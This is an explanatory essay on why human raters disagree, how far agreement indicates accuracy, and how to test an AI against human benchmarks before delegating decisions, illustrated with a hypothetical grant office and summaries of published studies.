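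Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not careless raters. This is plausible, but they can't fully establish it because they inferred the causes by reading the responses. If one response has 356 words and the other has 53, a reader can't tell whether a rater who chose the shorter one prefers short answers or clicked the wrong button. Three of the researchers also classified 100 further pairs independently, and their kappas for the full set of causes were only 0.59 and 0.58. Asking the original raters again would be a better test. The repeat rate of 68% suggests that some of the apparent preferences would change within three days.

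### When principles conflict or run out

Guidance can leave room for disagreement even if every sentence in it is clear. The office's guidance might say that grants should prevent homelessness and that people who can pay their own rent shouldn't receive them. Both principles favour paying an applicant with an eviction date and no savings, but they conflict on the funeral claim.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often this happens with preference labels. They borrowed the idea of discretion from legal theory, where it means the latitude that judges have when the law doesn't dictate an answer. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o say which of two responses each principle favoured, if either. Each pair of responses then falls into one of three groups:

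- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, so the rater has no discretion.
- *Conflict*: some principles favour one response and some the other, so the rater has to decide which principles matter more.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either response, so the rater can choose for any reason.

They applied this to two public datasets about harmful content, Anthropic's and PKU-SafeRLHF. Principles conflicted on 15 to 20% of pairs. The researchers counted which principle the human label matched in those conflicts and used the counts to rank the principles by priority. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories and avoiding racism and sexism ranked near the top, and being helpful ranked near the bottom. An office could do the same for each caseworker by counting how often that caseworker puts preventing homelessness ahead of the savings rule.

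The human labels also went against a consensus of principles in 28.9% of such pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The annotators weren't working from these 21 principles, so some may have been consistently following a different one. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle favours. GPT-4o's own preferences went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising because its judgments also determined the consensus.

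Writing more principles doesn't remove discretion. Buyl and colleagues note that a new principle makes indifference rarer but will probably create more conflicts. The office can reduce conflicts by ranking its principles, but someone then has to decide that preventing homelessness comes first.

### Comparing groups of raters

If people disagree because of their values, their judgments may differ by background. Most datasets have too few raters per item to check this. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings from 123 people in the United States, who all rated the same 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers aimed for a balance of age and ethnic groups, and later excluded 19 of the 123 raters for poor work.

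Among the ethnic groups, Latine raters agreed most with one another according to a measure of inter-rater reliability, but white raters agreed most according to the share who chose the most popular answer. The raters' majority answer differed from the safety experts' on 34% of conversations, nearly always because the experts considered a conversation unsafe and the majority didn't. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not yet separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

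In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them using the same 350 conversations. They fitted a short list of rules to each rater's labels, much as policy capturing fits weights, and compared it with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had apparently misunderstood the task, marking a harmless reply as unsafe because the *user* had said something harmful. Others marked replies as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and the instructions didn't make clear whether that was acceptable. So some of the disagreement in DICES comes from the instructions rather than people's values.

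Some differences between groups remained. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and asked about Mount Everest. Most Millennial raters called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that age caused the difference. A few conversations picked out in this way can only suggest what to investigate further.

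*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to AI-generated images with 637 raters, recruited evenly from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The differences were real but small. When raters judged how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.50 means no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, and 0.503 for Gen Z compared with Gen X.

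Combining age and ethnicity sometimes revealed more than either did alone. Black Gen Z raters agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as with outsiders, and Black Millennials about 1.3 times as much. But of the 15 combinations, only those two remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

Other research supports this. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites findings that raters' habits or moral values predict their safety labels better than their demographic group does, although demographic group is easier to record and still useful. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose the better action in various scenarios, and how often they chose actions that showed a given trait hardly varied between demographic groups.

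A group comparison can therefore miss a difference in values, because people of the same age and background often want different things. It can also suggest a difference in values where there is none, if one group knows a fact the other doesn't or reads an instruction differently. With only ten caseworkers, the grant office couldn't compare groups reliably. It would learn more by writing claims that differ only in what the savings are for, such as a funeral, a wedding or a car, and seeing which caseworkers change their decisions.

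### What discussion can settle

Discussion helps when one person has noticed something the others missed. A caseworker can point to the note about the funeral, or explain why the landlord's letter might not be a threat. But discussion can't supply an invoice that nobody has, and Chen and Zhang cite earlier research in which discussion failed because context was missing.

It may also fail to resolve differences in values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health on eight qualities. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scoring guide, rating practice examples and discussing where they differed. When they then worked alone, their agreement was low, with intraclass correlations ranging from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities. They disagreed more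 about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about replies to people with ADHD, for which clinical guidelines are less prescriptive.

The lowest figure was for how clearly a reply conveyed the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 on this, including nearly all of those a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that to score high, a reply had to say outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

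Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve. But if the scoring guide had required the AI to identify itself as AI in its reply, the two psychiatrists would probably have given similar scores, even if they still disagreed about whether the guide should require this. Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying an ambiguous policy often means making a choice about values. Rewriting the rule can therefore raise measured agreement without resolving the dispute over values.

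Discussion can do this too, especially if one person dominates. Suppose a senior caseworker argues against the funeral claim and all ten then vote to refuse. The others may have heard a good argument, or they may not have wanted to contradict a manager. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, makes a similar distinction between reducing arbitrary variation and losing worthwhile differences, either of which can raise agreement.

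The office can check which has happened by having caseworkers privately record their decisions and reasons before the discussion and again afterwards. If two separate groups discuss the same claim and each ends up with its most senior member's view, the consensus probably came from seniority. The office can also give the written arguments, without names, to caseworkers who weren't there. When it measures agreement, it should count only the private decisions from before the discussion.

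### What each cause means for delegation

The case for automation is strongest when caseworkers disagree because of slips, since they already share a policy, as they did on the rent claims. If the AI overlooks less than the caseworkers do, low agreement is no reason to keep such claims with people.

When information is missing, an AI that reads the same file is also guessing. The office should add a request for the invoice to the application form. An AI could request the invoice, but the decision should wait until it arrives.

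If caseworkers disagree because a rule is unclear, delegating these claims should wait until the office has rewritten the rule and caseworkers agree on new claims. Such claims are then reasonable candidates to delegate to AI.

When a case really supports two readings, the office could phone the landlord or adopt a default, such as treating an unclear letter as a threat of eviction. More guidance about savings won't help, and neither will asking more caseworkers. An AI can apply a default, but only if it recognises that the letter is unclear instead of confidently picking one reading.

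If the caseworkers disagree about values, the office has to choose a policy first, and who should make that choice is a separate question. An AI could then apply the policy even if some caseworkers still think it is wrong. A developer deciding how much each disputed label should count in training has to consider the same five causes of disagreement.

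## Checking whether agreement means accuracy

Suppose the office settles its policy on rent claims, so that each claim has one right answer. If two caseworkers then disagree about whether to approve a claim, one of them is wrong. If they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, and whether to delegate such claims depends on how often they are both wrong.

### From agreement to an error rate

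Agreement does reveal accuracy if people's mistakes are independent. Suppose each of two caseworkers wrongly decides a share e of claims, and one person's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. They agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − e)², or if both are wrong, which has probability e². So:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

If two people agree on 68% of claims, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.32, and each person's error rate e is either 0.2 or 0.8. Two people who are wrong 80% of the time agree as often as two who are right 80% of the time, though an office will usually know enough about its staff to rule out the higher error rate. On the same assumption, 82% agreement implies 10% error, and 98% agreement implies 1%.

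The formula only works when there is a right answer. People who chose between chatbot replies also repeated their own choices 68% of the time, but that doesn't mean a fifth of their choices were errors.

With three caseworkers, the office can even estimate each person's accuracy separately. If two people are right with probabilities p and q, then:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of claims, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the figures for the two pairs that include A and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. This equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of claims A gets right, so A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C. The calculation doesn't require knowing the right answer to any claim, but it does depend on A, B and C making their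 errors independently.

### When people make the same mistakes

Two caseworkers who trained together or use the same table of rents will tend to go wrong on the same claims. If r is the correlation between their errors, they are both wrong with probability e² + re(1 − e), and the formula becomes:

agreement = 1 − 2e(1 − e)(1 − r)

The same 90% agreement is then compatible with very different error rates:

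| Correlation between errors | Error rate of each caseworker |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 11.3% |
| 0.75 | 27.6% |
| 0.8 | 50% |

The office can't work out the correlation from the agreement rate, because measuring it requires knowing which decisions were wrong. It can only work out a minimum error rate. Each disagreement includes one mistake, so two people who disagree on 10% of claims must have an average error rate of at least 5%.

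Even a few shared mistakes can make the office think errors are falling when they are rising. Suppose ten caseworkers each get 10% of ordinary claims wrong, independently. Then claims with forged tenancy agreements, which fool every caseworker, come to make up 5% of the total. Each caseworker's error rate rises from 10% to 14.5%. But agreement between pairs of caseworkers also rises, from 82% to 82.9%, because they all make the same mistake on the forgeries. Anyone who applied the formula for independent errors would conclude that the error rate had fallen to 9.4%.

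The ten caseworkers would be unanimous on 38% of all claims, and wrong on 13% of those. If their errors were fully independent, all ten would be wrong on an ordinary claim about once in ten billion. When they split with a clear majority, the majority would almost always be right. If the office delegated all the unanimous claims, it would delegate every forgery.

Hiring more caseworkers doesn't solve this. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* models the correlation between two judges' numerical estimates as a result of the situation they are judging in, which makes it possible to compare the benefit of adding a judge with that of adding a piece of information. Under a standard formula, averaging the awards of n equally accurate caseworkers whose errors correlate at r is as good as averaging those of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten caseworkers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent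 to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly fewer than two. The office would probably improve its awards more by phoning the landlord once than by adding caseworkers.

### Whether experts have to agree

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that agreement is necessary for expertise. Two people who both know the right answer will give the same one, so when two supposed experts keep disagreeing, at least one of them lacks the expertise. Einhorn also distinguished two ways of agreeing, as Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues explain in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019). People agree "in fact" if they make the same decisions, and "in principle" if they agree about which information matters and how to weigh it. The caseworkers who shared a policy on rent claims but applied it erratically agreed in principle much more than in fact.

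David Weiss and James Shanteau objected to using consensus as a stand-in for the right answer, because people may agree on poor answers. A real expert in a room of novices would also look like the worst judge there. They proposed scoring each person on their own answers instead, with an index they call CWS:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a person's answers differ between cases, and inconsistency is how much they differ when the same case is repeated. Suppose a caseworker assesses two claims twice, awarding £400 and then £600 for one, and £1,000 and then £1,200 for the other. The variance between claims is 360,000 and the variance between repeats is 20,000, so the index, their ratio, is 18. A caseworker who always set awards by the first letter of the applicant's surname would score even higher. Weiss and Shanteau acknowledge that a high score is necessary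 for expertise but not sufficient.

Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested both approaches on tasks with undisputed right answers. Twenty students added and multiplied numbers in their heads under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a mark on the floor. The researchers ranked the participants by accuracy, by CWS, and by how close they came to the group's average answer.

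| | Mental arithmetic | Golf putting |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of CWS ranking with accuracy ranking | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Correlation of consensus ranking with accuracy ranking | 0.70 | 0.89 |

So consensus, which Weiss had criticised, did better than the index he had helped invent. Weiss and colleagues conclude that consensus can replace correct answers when the task is one that people do reasonably well. That is a fair reading of their results, but the grant office would need to know that its caseworkers do the task reasonably well before it could use consensus this way.

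### Do people who agree with their colleagues get more right?

Kurvers and colleagues found similar results on a larger scale. They calculated how often each rater gave the same yes-or-no answer as the other raters and compared this with the rater's accuracy.

| Task | Raters | Cases | Correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
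| Skin cancer on magnified images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Geopolitical forecasts | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

The most accurate raters gave similar answers, while the least accurate made different mistakes. Around 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to identify the better raters. Groups of three whose members tended to agree also made more accurate majority decisions, contrary to the common advice to make groups as diverse as possible.

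The reason follows from the formula for independent errors. Among ten caseworkers, the expected gap between two people's average agreement with their colleagues is:

gap in agreement = gap in accuracy × 8/9 × (2 × average accuracy of the other eight − 1)

If the other eight are right 80% of the time, someone who is 10 percentage points more accurate than a colleague will agree with the group about 5 points more often. If the other eight are right half the time, accuracy makes no difference to agreement. If they are right only 30% of the time, the more accurate person will agree with the group about 4 points *less* often. In simulations, the link usually held but weakened when raters' errors were correlated. Kurvers and colleagues note that it can still break down if the correlations differ systematically between groups of raters or cases.

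This is good evidence that agreement can identify accurate *people*, but an office choosing what to delegate needs to identify *claims* that people judge accurately. Kurvers and colleagues also split the cases by whether the majority was right. Raters who resembled the others were more accurate only on the cases the majority got right. On the cases the majority got wrong, which the researchers call "wicked", resembling the others was no sign of accuracy. An office could therefore use this method to decide whose judgment to trust in general, but not to find the claims that nearly everyone gets wrong.

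Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, looked for a similar link among professional experts and mostly didn't find one. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) covers 40 panels of at least ten experts each, who had estimated 586 quantities whose true values later became known. For each quantity, the experts gave a middle estimate and a range they considered 90% likely to contain the true value. Cooke scored them partly on statistical accuracy, meaning how well the true values fitted the experts' stated probabilities.

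Panels that agreed more were not reliably more accurate. When more of a panel's middle estimates fell on the same side of the truth, its experts tended to have lower statistical accuracy, but the panel's average estimates tended to have smaller percentage errors. Both correlations were weak.

Within each panel, Cooke counted two experts as agreeing if their 90% ranges both contained the true value or both missed it. The correlation between an expert's agreement with the panel and that expert's statistical accuracy averaged −0.08, close to zero. But it was strongly positive in some panels and strongly negative in others, depending on the panel's overall accuracy. The experts who agreed most with the others were the more accurate ones in accurate panels and the less accurate ones in inaccurate panels. Cooke calls this "hardly surprising", and it is roughly what the formula for caseworkers predicts,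 since agreement there changes from a sign of accuracy to a sign of error as the group becomes unreliable.

An office can't copy Cooke's measures of agreement directly, because they compare each estimate with the true value, and an office that knew the true values wouldn't need agreement as a substitute. Still, his comparison between panels is more relevant to delegation than a comparison between individuals, because each panel worked on a different subject, much as caseworkers decide different kinds of claim.

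### How people come to agree on the wrong answer

People can agree and still be wrong when they all apply a rule of thumb from a setting where it works to one where it doesn't. Davis (2000), in *The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks*, asked auditors to estimate how often errors occur in three industries. In manufacturing, auditors closer to the consensus were also more accurate, whatever their experience. In natural resources, this was true only of auditors with more than 12 months' experience of the industry, and in banking only of those with more than 36 months. The less experienced auditors seem to have based their guesses on the error rates they knew from manufacturing, so they agreed with one another but were inaccurate.

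None of these auditors was careless, and their rule was sensible for someone with nothing better. An office could easily have the same problem with a new kind of claim. If caseworkers who have only handled private tenancies start receiving shared-ownership claims, they may all apply the private-tenancy rule, and the office would see high agreement in the first month. Agreement among people with long experience of shared-ownership claims would be better evidence of accuracy.

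People may also agree because they have all seen something that should not have affected them. Itiel Dror and colleagues argued in 2018 that irrelevant context can raise the consensus among forensic examiners without making them more accurate. Suppose two examiners compare fingerprints so smudged that they can only guess, and half of the pairs match. They agree half the time, and each is right half the time. Now suppose a detective tells both examiners in every case that the suspect looks guilty, and each then declares a match 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of cases, but each is still right only half the time.

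If the detective is usually right about suspects, the examiners' accuracy will rise too, but the procedure is still flawed because a court would treat the detective's suspicion and two fingerprint matches as three separate pieces of evidence, when the matches only repeat the suspicion. In the grant office, a note on the file reading "possible fraud, see previous claim" could similarly influence all ten caseworkers.

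Errors are hardest to notice when they come from a standard that everybody applies correctly. Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis by checking an X-ray for a fixed set of features. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade, which led some people to suspect causes outside the knee, such as stress. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues tested this explanation in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), using 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 people. Black patients had severe pain in 58% of observations, compared with 38% for patients overall, and their pain averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale.

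The researchers trained an algorithm to predict patients' reported pain from X-rays alone. According to slides published by the National Academies, the standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the algorithm's severity score for 43%. So the X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the grade leaves out, as Stanford's institute for human-centred AI also suggests. Among patients in severe pain, using the algorithm's score instead of the radiologists' to decide eligibility for treatment would have doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified.

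This argument assumes that the algorithm didn't pick up something else in the image that correlates with pain, such as a sign of which clinic took the X-ray. More than half of the gap also remains unexplained. But agreement between radiologists could not have revealed the problem, because however reliably they apply the grade, they all leave out whatever it omits. Training them to apply it more consistently would raise their agreement without correcting the omission.

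An AI trained on radiologists' grades would learn the same omission and still score well when compared with radiologists. But developers have a practical reason to train it that way. According to the slides, every hospital's archive has X-rays with a radiologist's reading, while X-rays matched with patients' own reports of pain are much harder to find.

### Checking the claims that everyone agrees on

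To find shared errors, the office has to compare some agreed decisions with information the caseworkers didn't have. Later outcomes are the most obvious source. In the mammogram data that Kurvers and colleagues used, a woman counted as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 12 months, and as healthy if she remained free of cancer for two years. For the skin lesions, a panel of specialists examined the tissue. The panel's answer is still a human judgment, but it is based on more evidence than the photograph the dermatologists saw.

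Grant decisions are harder to check against outcomes. The office can find out whether a tenant who received a grant was evicted anyway. But if it refused a tenant who then kept their home, the refusal may have been correct, or a relative may have lent the money. If the refused tenant was evicted, nobody can know whether a grant would have prevented it.

The office could instead have senior staff fully investigate a random sample of old claims, with bank records and calls to landlords. The sample must include unanimous claims, because investigating only disputed ones would never uncover the forgeries. The sample can be small if shared errors are common. With 13% of unanimous decisions wrong, investigating 30 of them gives a 98% chance of finding at least one mistake. If only 1% were wrong, the chance would be about 26%, so finding no mistakes in 30 claims would be weak evidence against rarer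 errors.

Another option is to mix in cases whose answers somebody already knows. In the panels Cooke studies, experts answer test questions from their own field, 14 on average, alongside the questions people want answered. Analysts then give more weight to experts who did well on the test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found that this produces better forecasts than weighting all the experts equally. Across 49 panels, the average error was 2.2 times the true value with performance weighting and 3.8 times with equal weighting, though a few very large errors strongly influence these averages.

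The office could do this by slipping invented claims into the ordinary queue, some with forged documents. If all ten caseworkers approve a forgery, the office has directly found an error they share. But the test claims can include only the traps their writer has thought of. If the writer also relies on the outdated rent table, the official answers will be wrong in the same way as the caseworkers'.

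Raters who trained elsewhere can help reveal errors that the office's caseworkers share. The office could send a batch of claims that its caseworkers judged unanimously to caseworkers in another city, or to debt advisers who work with the same households. If the outsiders agree among themselves on a different answer, at least one group has a shared error. Experts and crowdworkers showed a similar split when they scored news summaries, with each group consistent internally but hardly agreeing with the other. If the outsiders give the same answer as the office, that is stronger evidence than another opinion from within the office, but it isn't proof, because both groups may have learned from the same manual or use the same AI adviser.

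### Asking people to predict one another's answers

Sometimes a few people know the truth but the majority outvotes them. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) introduces a way to find such cases without knowing the right answer. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

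The best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is the state's most famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. According to PsyPost, nearly everyone expected others to say yes, but far fewer people actually said yes, so "no" was the surprisingly popular answer.

Suppose people roughly know how a crowd would vote on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If it were, 90% would say yes, and if it weren't, 60% would still say yes. Few people are certain of the answer, so most predictions of the vote fall between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the real vote is 60% yes. The average prediction must be higher than that, which means "no" gets more votes than predicted. A simple majority vote would have chosen "yes". Weighting the votes by confidence might not help either, because people who wrongly think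 Philadelphia is the capital can be just as confident as those who know it's Harrisburg.

The researchers tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks. According to MIT, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. That is a useful gain, but the method still made nearly four-fifths as many errors as a simple majority vote. Seung told PsyPost that the method is elitist because it tries to find the people with expert knowledge, but democratic because it doesn't assume in advance who they are.

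Suppose eight of the ten caseworkers in the grant office accept a forged tenancy agreement and two spot the forgery. The eight predict that all ten will accept it. The two know the forgery is good, so they predict that nine will. On average, the caseworkers expect 2% of the office to reject the agreement, but 20% do. The office should treat this gap as a reason to investigate the claim, but not necessarily to refuse it, because with only ten people, one eccentric caseworker could produce a similar pattern.

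The method also makes less sense when people disagree about values. If refusing the funeral claim were surprisingly popular, this might only show that caseworkers overestimate their colleagues' generosity. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method for questions such as artistic merit and legal disputes, but it is less clear what it would mean for the surprisingly popular answer to be correct in those cases.

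The method's main limitation for delegation is that it can never overturn a unanimous answer. If all ten caseworkers accept a forgery, acceptance has 100% of the votes and nobody can have predicted a higher share, so someone still has to check the document with the landlord.

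## Comparing an AI with the people it would replace

All the measurements so far describe people. Before the office delegates rent claims, it also needs to know how well a particular AI decides them. The usual test is whether the AI agrees with people at least as often as people agree with one another. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) traces the use of this standard in the machine scoring of students' answers to a 2013 paper.

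The test works if everyone's mistakes are independent, because a more accurate AI then gets a higher score. If each caseworker is wrong on 20% of claims, two of them agree on 68%, and an AI with the same error rate would also agree with a caseworker on 68%. An AI that is wrong on 10% would agree on 74%, and one that is never wrong would agree on 80%.

This changes when caseworkers make the same errors. Suppose one claim in ten rests on a forged tenancy agreement that fools every caseworker, and each caseworker independently gets 10% of the other claims wrong.

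| Compared with a caseworker | Claims decided wrongly | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another caseworker | 19% | 83.8% |
| An AI that errs as often on ordinary claims and accepts every forgery | 19% | 83.8% |
| An AI that is never wrong | 0% | 81% |

The perfect AI fails the test because it disagrees with every caseworker about every forgery, while the AI that accepts forgeries passes. Without the forgeries, the perfect AI would agree with each caseworker on 90% of claims, above the 82% on which caseworkers agree with each other. If an AI fails the test, the office should investigate the claims on which it and the caseworkers disagree before concluding that the AI is worse.

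### Thresholds in essay scoring

The longest-used rules of this kind come from automated essay scoring. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out guidelines that testing programmes still use. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, give the three thresholds:

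- The quadratic weighted kappa, or the correlation, between machine and human scores is at least 0.70.
- The weighted kappa between machine and human is less than 0.10 below the one between two humans.
- The average machine score is within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

The minimum is set at 0.70 because its square is about 0.5, which means the machine accounts for roughly half the variation in scores. The fixed minimum and the comparison with humans catch different problems. If two human raters have a weighted kappa of only 0.60, a machine at 0.55 is close to their level but still fails the minimum. If the humans reach 0.92, a machine at 0.75 passes the minimum but falls too far below them. An office that used only the comparison with people would accept an AI as inconsistent as its least consistent team.

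The third threshold is meant to catch machines that score too generously or too harshly, but an overall average can hide differences between groups. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports notable gaps between average machine and human scores for some demographic groups taking the GRE, a graduate admissions test.

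The 0.70 threshold was written for earlier software, but *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) still gives it as the generally accepted minimum when language models score essays, with 0.80 as a sign of strong agreement. The paper on school assessments also gives targets for exact matches, 85% on a two-point scale and 60% on a six-point scale. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) found that most studies use human ratings as the benchmark and that weighted kappa is the most common measure of agreement.

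Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for machines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests. Some programmes now delegate most of the scoring to machines. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a scoring engine handled 9.69 million written responses in the state's reading and writing exams, and about 72% received only a machine score. People scored the rest, including a random sample of about 10% of responses, without seeing the engine's scores. Every exam question met the agency's criteria on the random sample.

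A random check like this is worth copying, because it measures agreement on ordinary cases throughout the exam. But the agency also retrained the engine during the exam to reflect how the human raters were scoring. If those raters all undervalued some kind of essay, the retrained engine would probably undervalue it too, and the agreement figures would still look good.

### How high the benchmark should be

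Human-human agreement can also be too easy a target. Human raters make mistakes, so a machine without random error should agree with either of two raters more than they agree with each other. In the theory that testing companies use, a response's true score is the average of the scores that many raters would give it. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.64 and their errors are independent, a machine that always gave the true score would correlate with each rater at √0.64 = 0.80.

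Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives two ceilings for weighted kappa from this theory. The higher is the kappa a perfect machine could reach despite errors in the human scores, and the lower is the kappa a machine could reach if it made as much error as a human. The lower ceiling is the relevant one when a machine replaces a single rater. Organisations can estimate both from data in which two people scored each essay.

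Casabianca and colleagues measure how well the machine predicts the true score:

proportional reduction in error = 1 − (machine's mean squared error against the true score / variance of the true scores)

The proportional reduction is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a machine no better than giving every response the average score. On one English-language exam question it was 0.986. The paper's figures imply that the machine's scores on that question correlated with a human rater's at about 0.90, higher than the 0.823 correlation between the two human raters. On a different question, the usual statistics looked excellent (a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in averages), but the proportional reduction was only 0.25.

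These measures correct for noise but not for shared error, because a "true score" is only the average score raters would give. The rents that all five caseworkers took from an outdated table would count as true. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, makes a related objection to a 2012 study that found machines as accurate as human readers. The study never defined the writing skill its scores were supposed to measure, and half of its samples were one-paragraph responses instead of essays.

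### Splitting the comparison by how far people agree

A single overall figure can hide poor performance on the cases an office most wants to delegate. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, used a public dataset in which five people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared the majority answer with that of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and sorted the items by how the people had split. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha:

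| How the five people split | Share of items | People with one another | AI with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| At most three agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The AI gave a different answer on about 11% of the items on which all five people agreed. Overall, it seems to do as well as a person, but its apparent advantage comes from the items on which the people disagreed.

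An AI would get part of this advantage whatever it answered. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, any third answer must match one of them. On such questions, a coin flip would agree with each person half the time, even though the two people never agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues showed with simulated data that random labels can look better than human ones when enough items are disputed.

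The 1.00 in the first row is also guaranteed, because the researchers selected those items for unanimity. A sixth person would surely have disagreed with the other five on some of them, so the gap between 1.00 and 0.83 exaggerates the AI's shortfall. The people are also compared with one another as individuals, while the AI is compared with their majority, which is less noisy. A fairer test would compare the AI and one person separately with the same group of other people.

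*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, a study of how chatbots respond to disagreement, shows why it is still useful to look separately at the cases where human coders agreed. On the question that asked for a four-way distinction, the AI judge's kappa with a human coder was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between the two human coders. By the usual test, the judge had nearly matched a person. But in cases where the coders agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. The kappas came from different samples (320 responses for the judge and 100 for the second coder), but an office would want to see both the kappa comparison and the match rate.

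### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the fairer comparison into a statistical test. The test needs at least three people to have judged the same set of cases, usually 50 to 100. For example, caseworkers A, B and C and an AI might each decide the same 100 claims.

1. *Leave one person out.* The office sets A aside and, for each claim, counts how many of B and C agree with A and how many agree with the AI.
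2. *Compare.* Suppose A matches more of the others on 15 claims, the AI matches more on 12, and they tie on 73. Ties count for both, so the AI does at least as well as A on 85% of claims, and A does at least as well as the AI on 88%.
3. *Allow for cost.* An AI is cheaper than a person, so the test subtracts an allowance from A's figure. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled workers and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers. With an allowance of 0.2, the AI's 0.85 has to beat 0.68, and a paired t-test checks that the lead is unlikely to be luck. Here it is (p is about 0.001), so the AI wins against A.
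4. *Repeat and correct.* The office does the same for B and C. Running several tests gives luck more chances, so a standard correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, limits the expected share of false wins to 5%.
5. *Compute the winning rate.* This is the share of people the AI beat. At 0.5 or more, the AI passes. With three caseworkers, it has to beat two.

The AI "won" against A although A was closer to the others more often. With an allowance of 0.1, the AI would not have won on the same results (p ≈ 0.09). In the paper's experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with an allowance above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with an allowance below 0.05.

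Calderon and colleagues suggest the largest allowance for experts because their time is expensive and their labels are reliable. That makes sense for labelling research data, but in a grant office or a hospital, the decisions that need experts are often those where mistakes do the most harm, which is a reason for a smaller allowance. The paper does list the consequences of mistakes among the factors to consider when setting the allowance.

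They tested six models on ten datasets. Four of the models could also handle the two datasets with images. With a plain prompt, the results were:

| Task | People | Human agreement | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How two words are related | Crowdworkers | 33% of pairs | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 69% of pairs | 2 of 6 |
| Which chatbot conversation is better | Experts | 66% of pairs | 0 of 6 |
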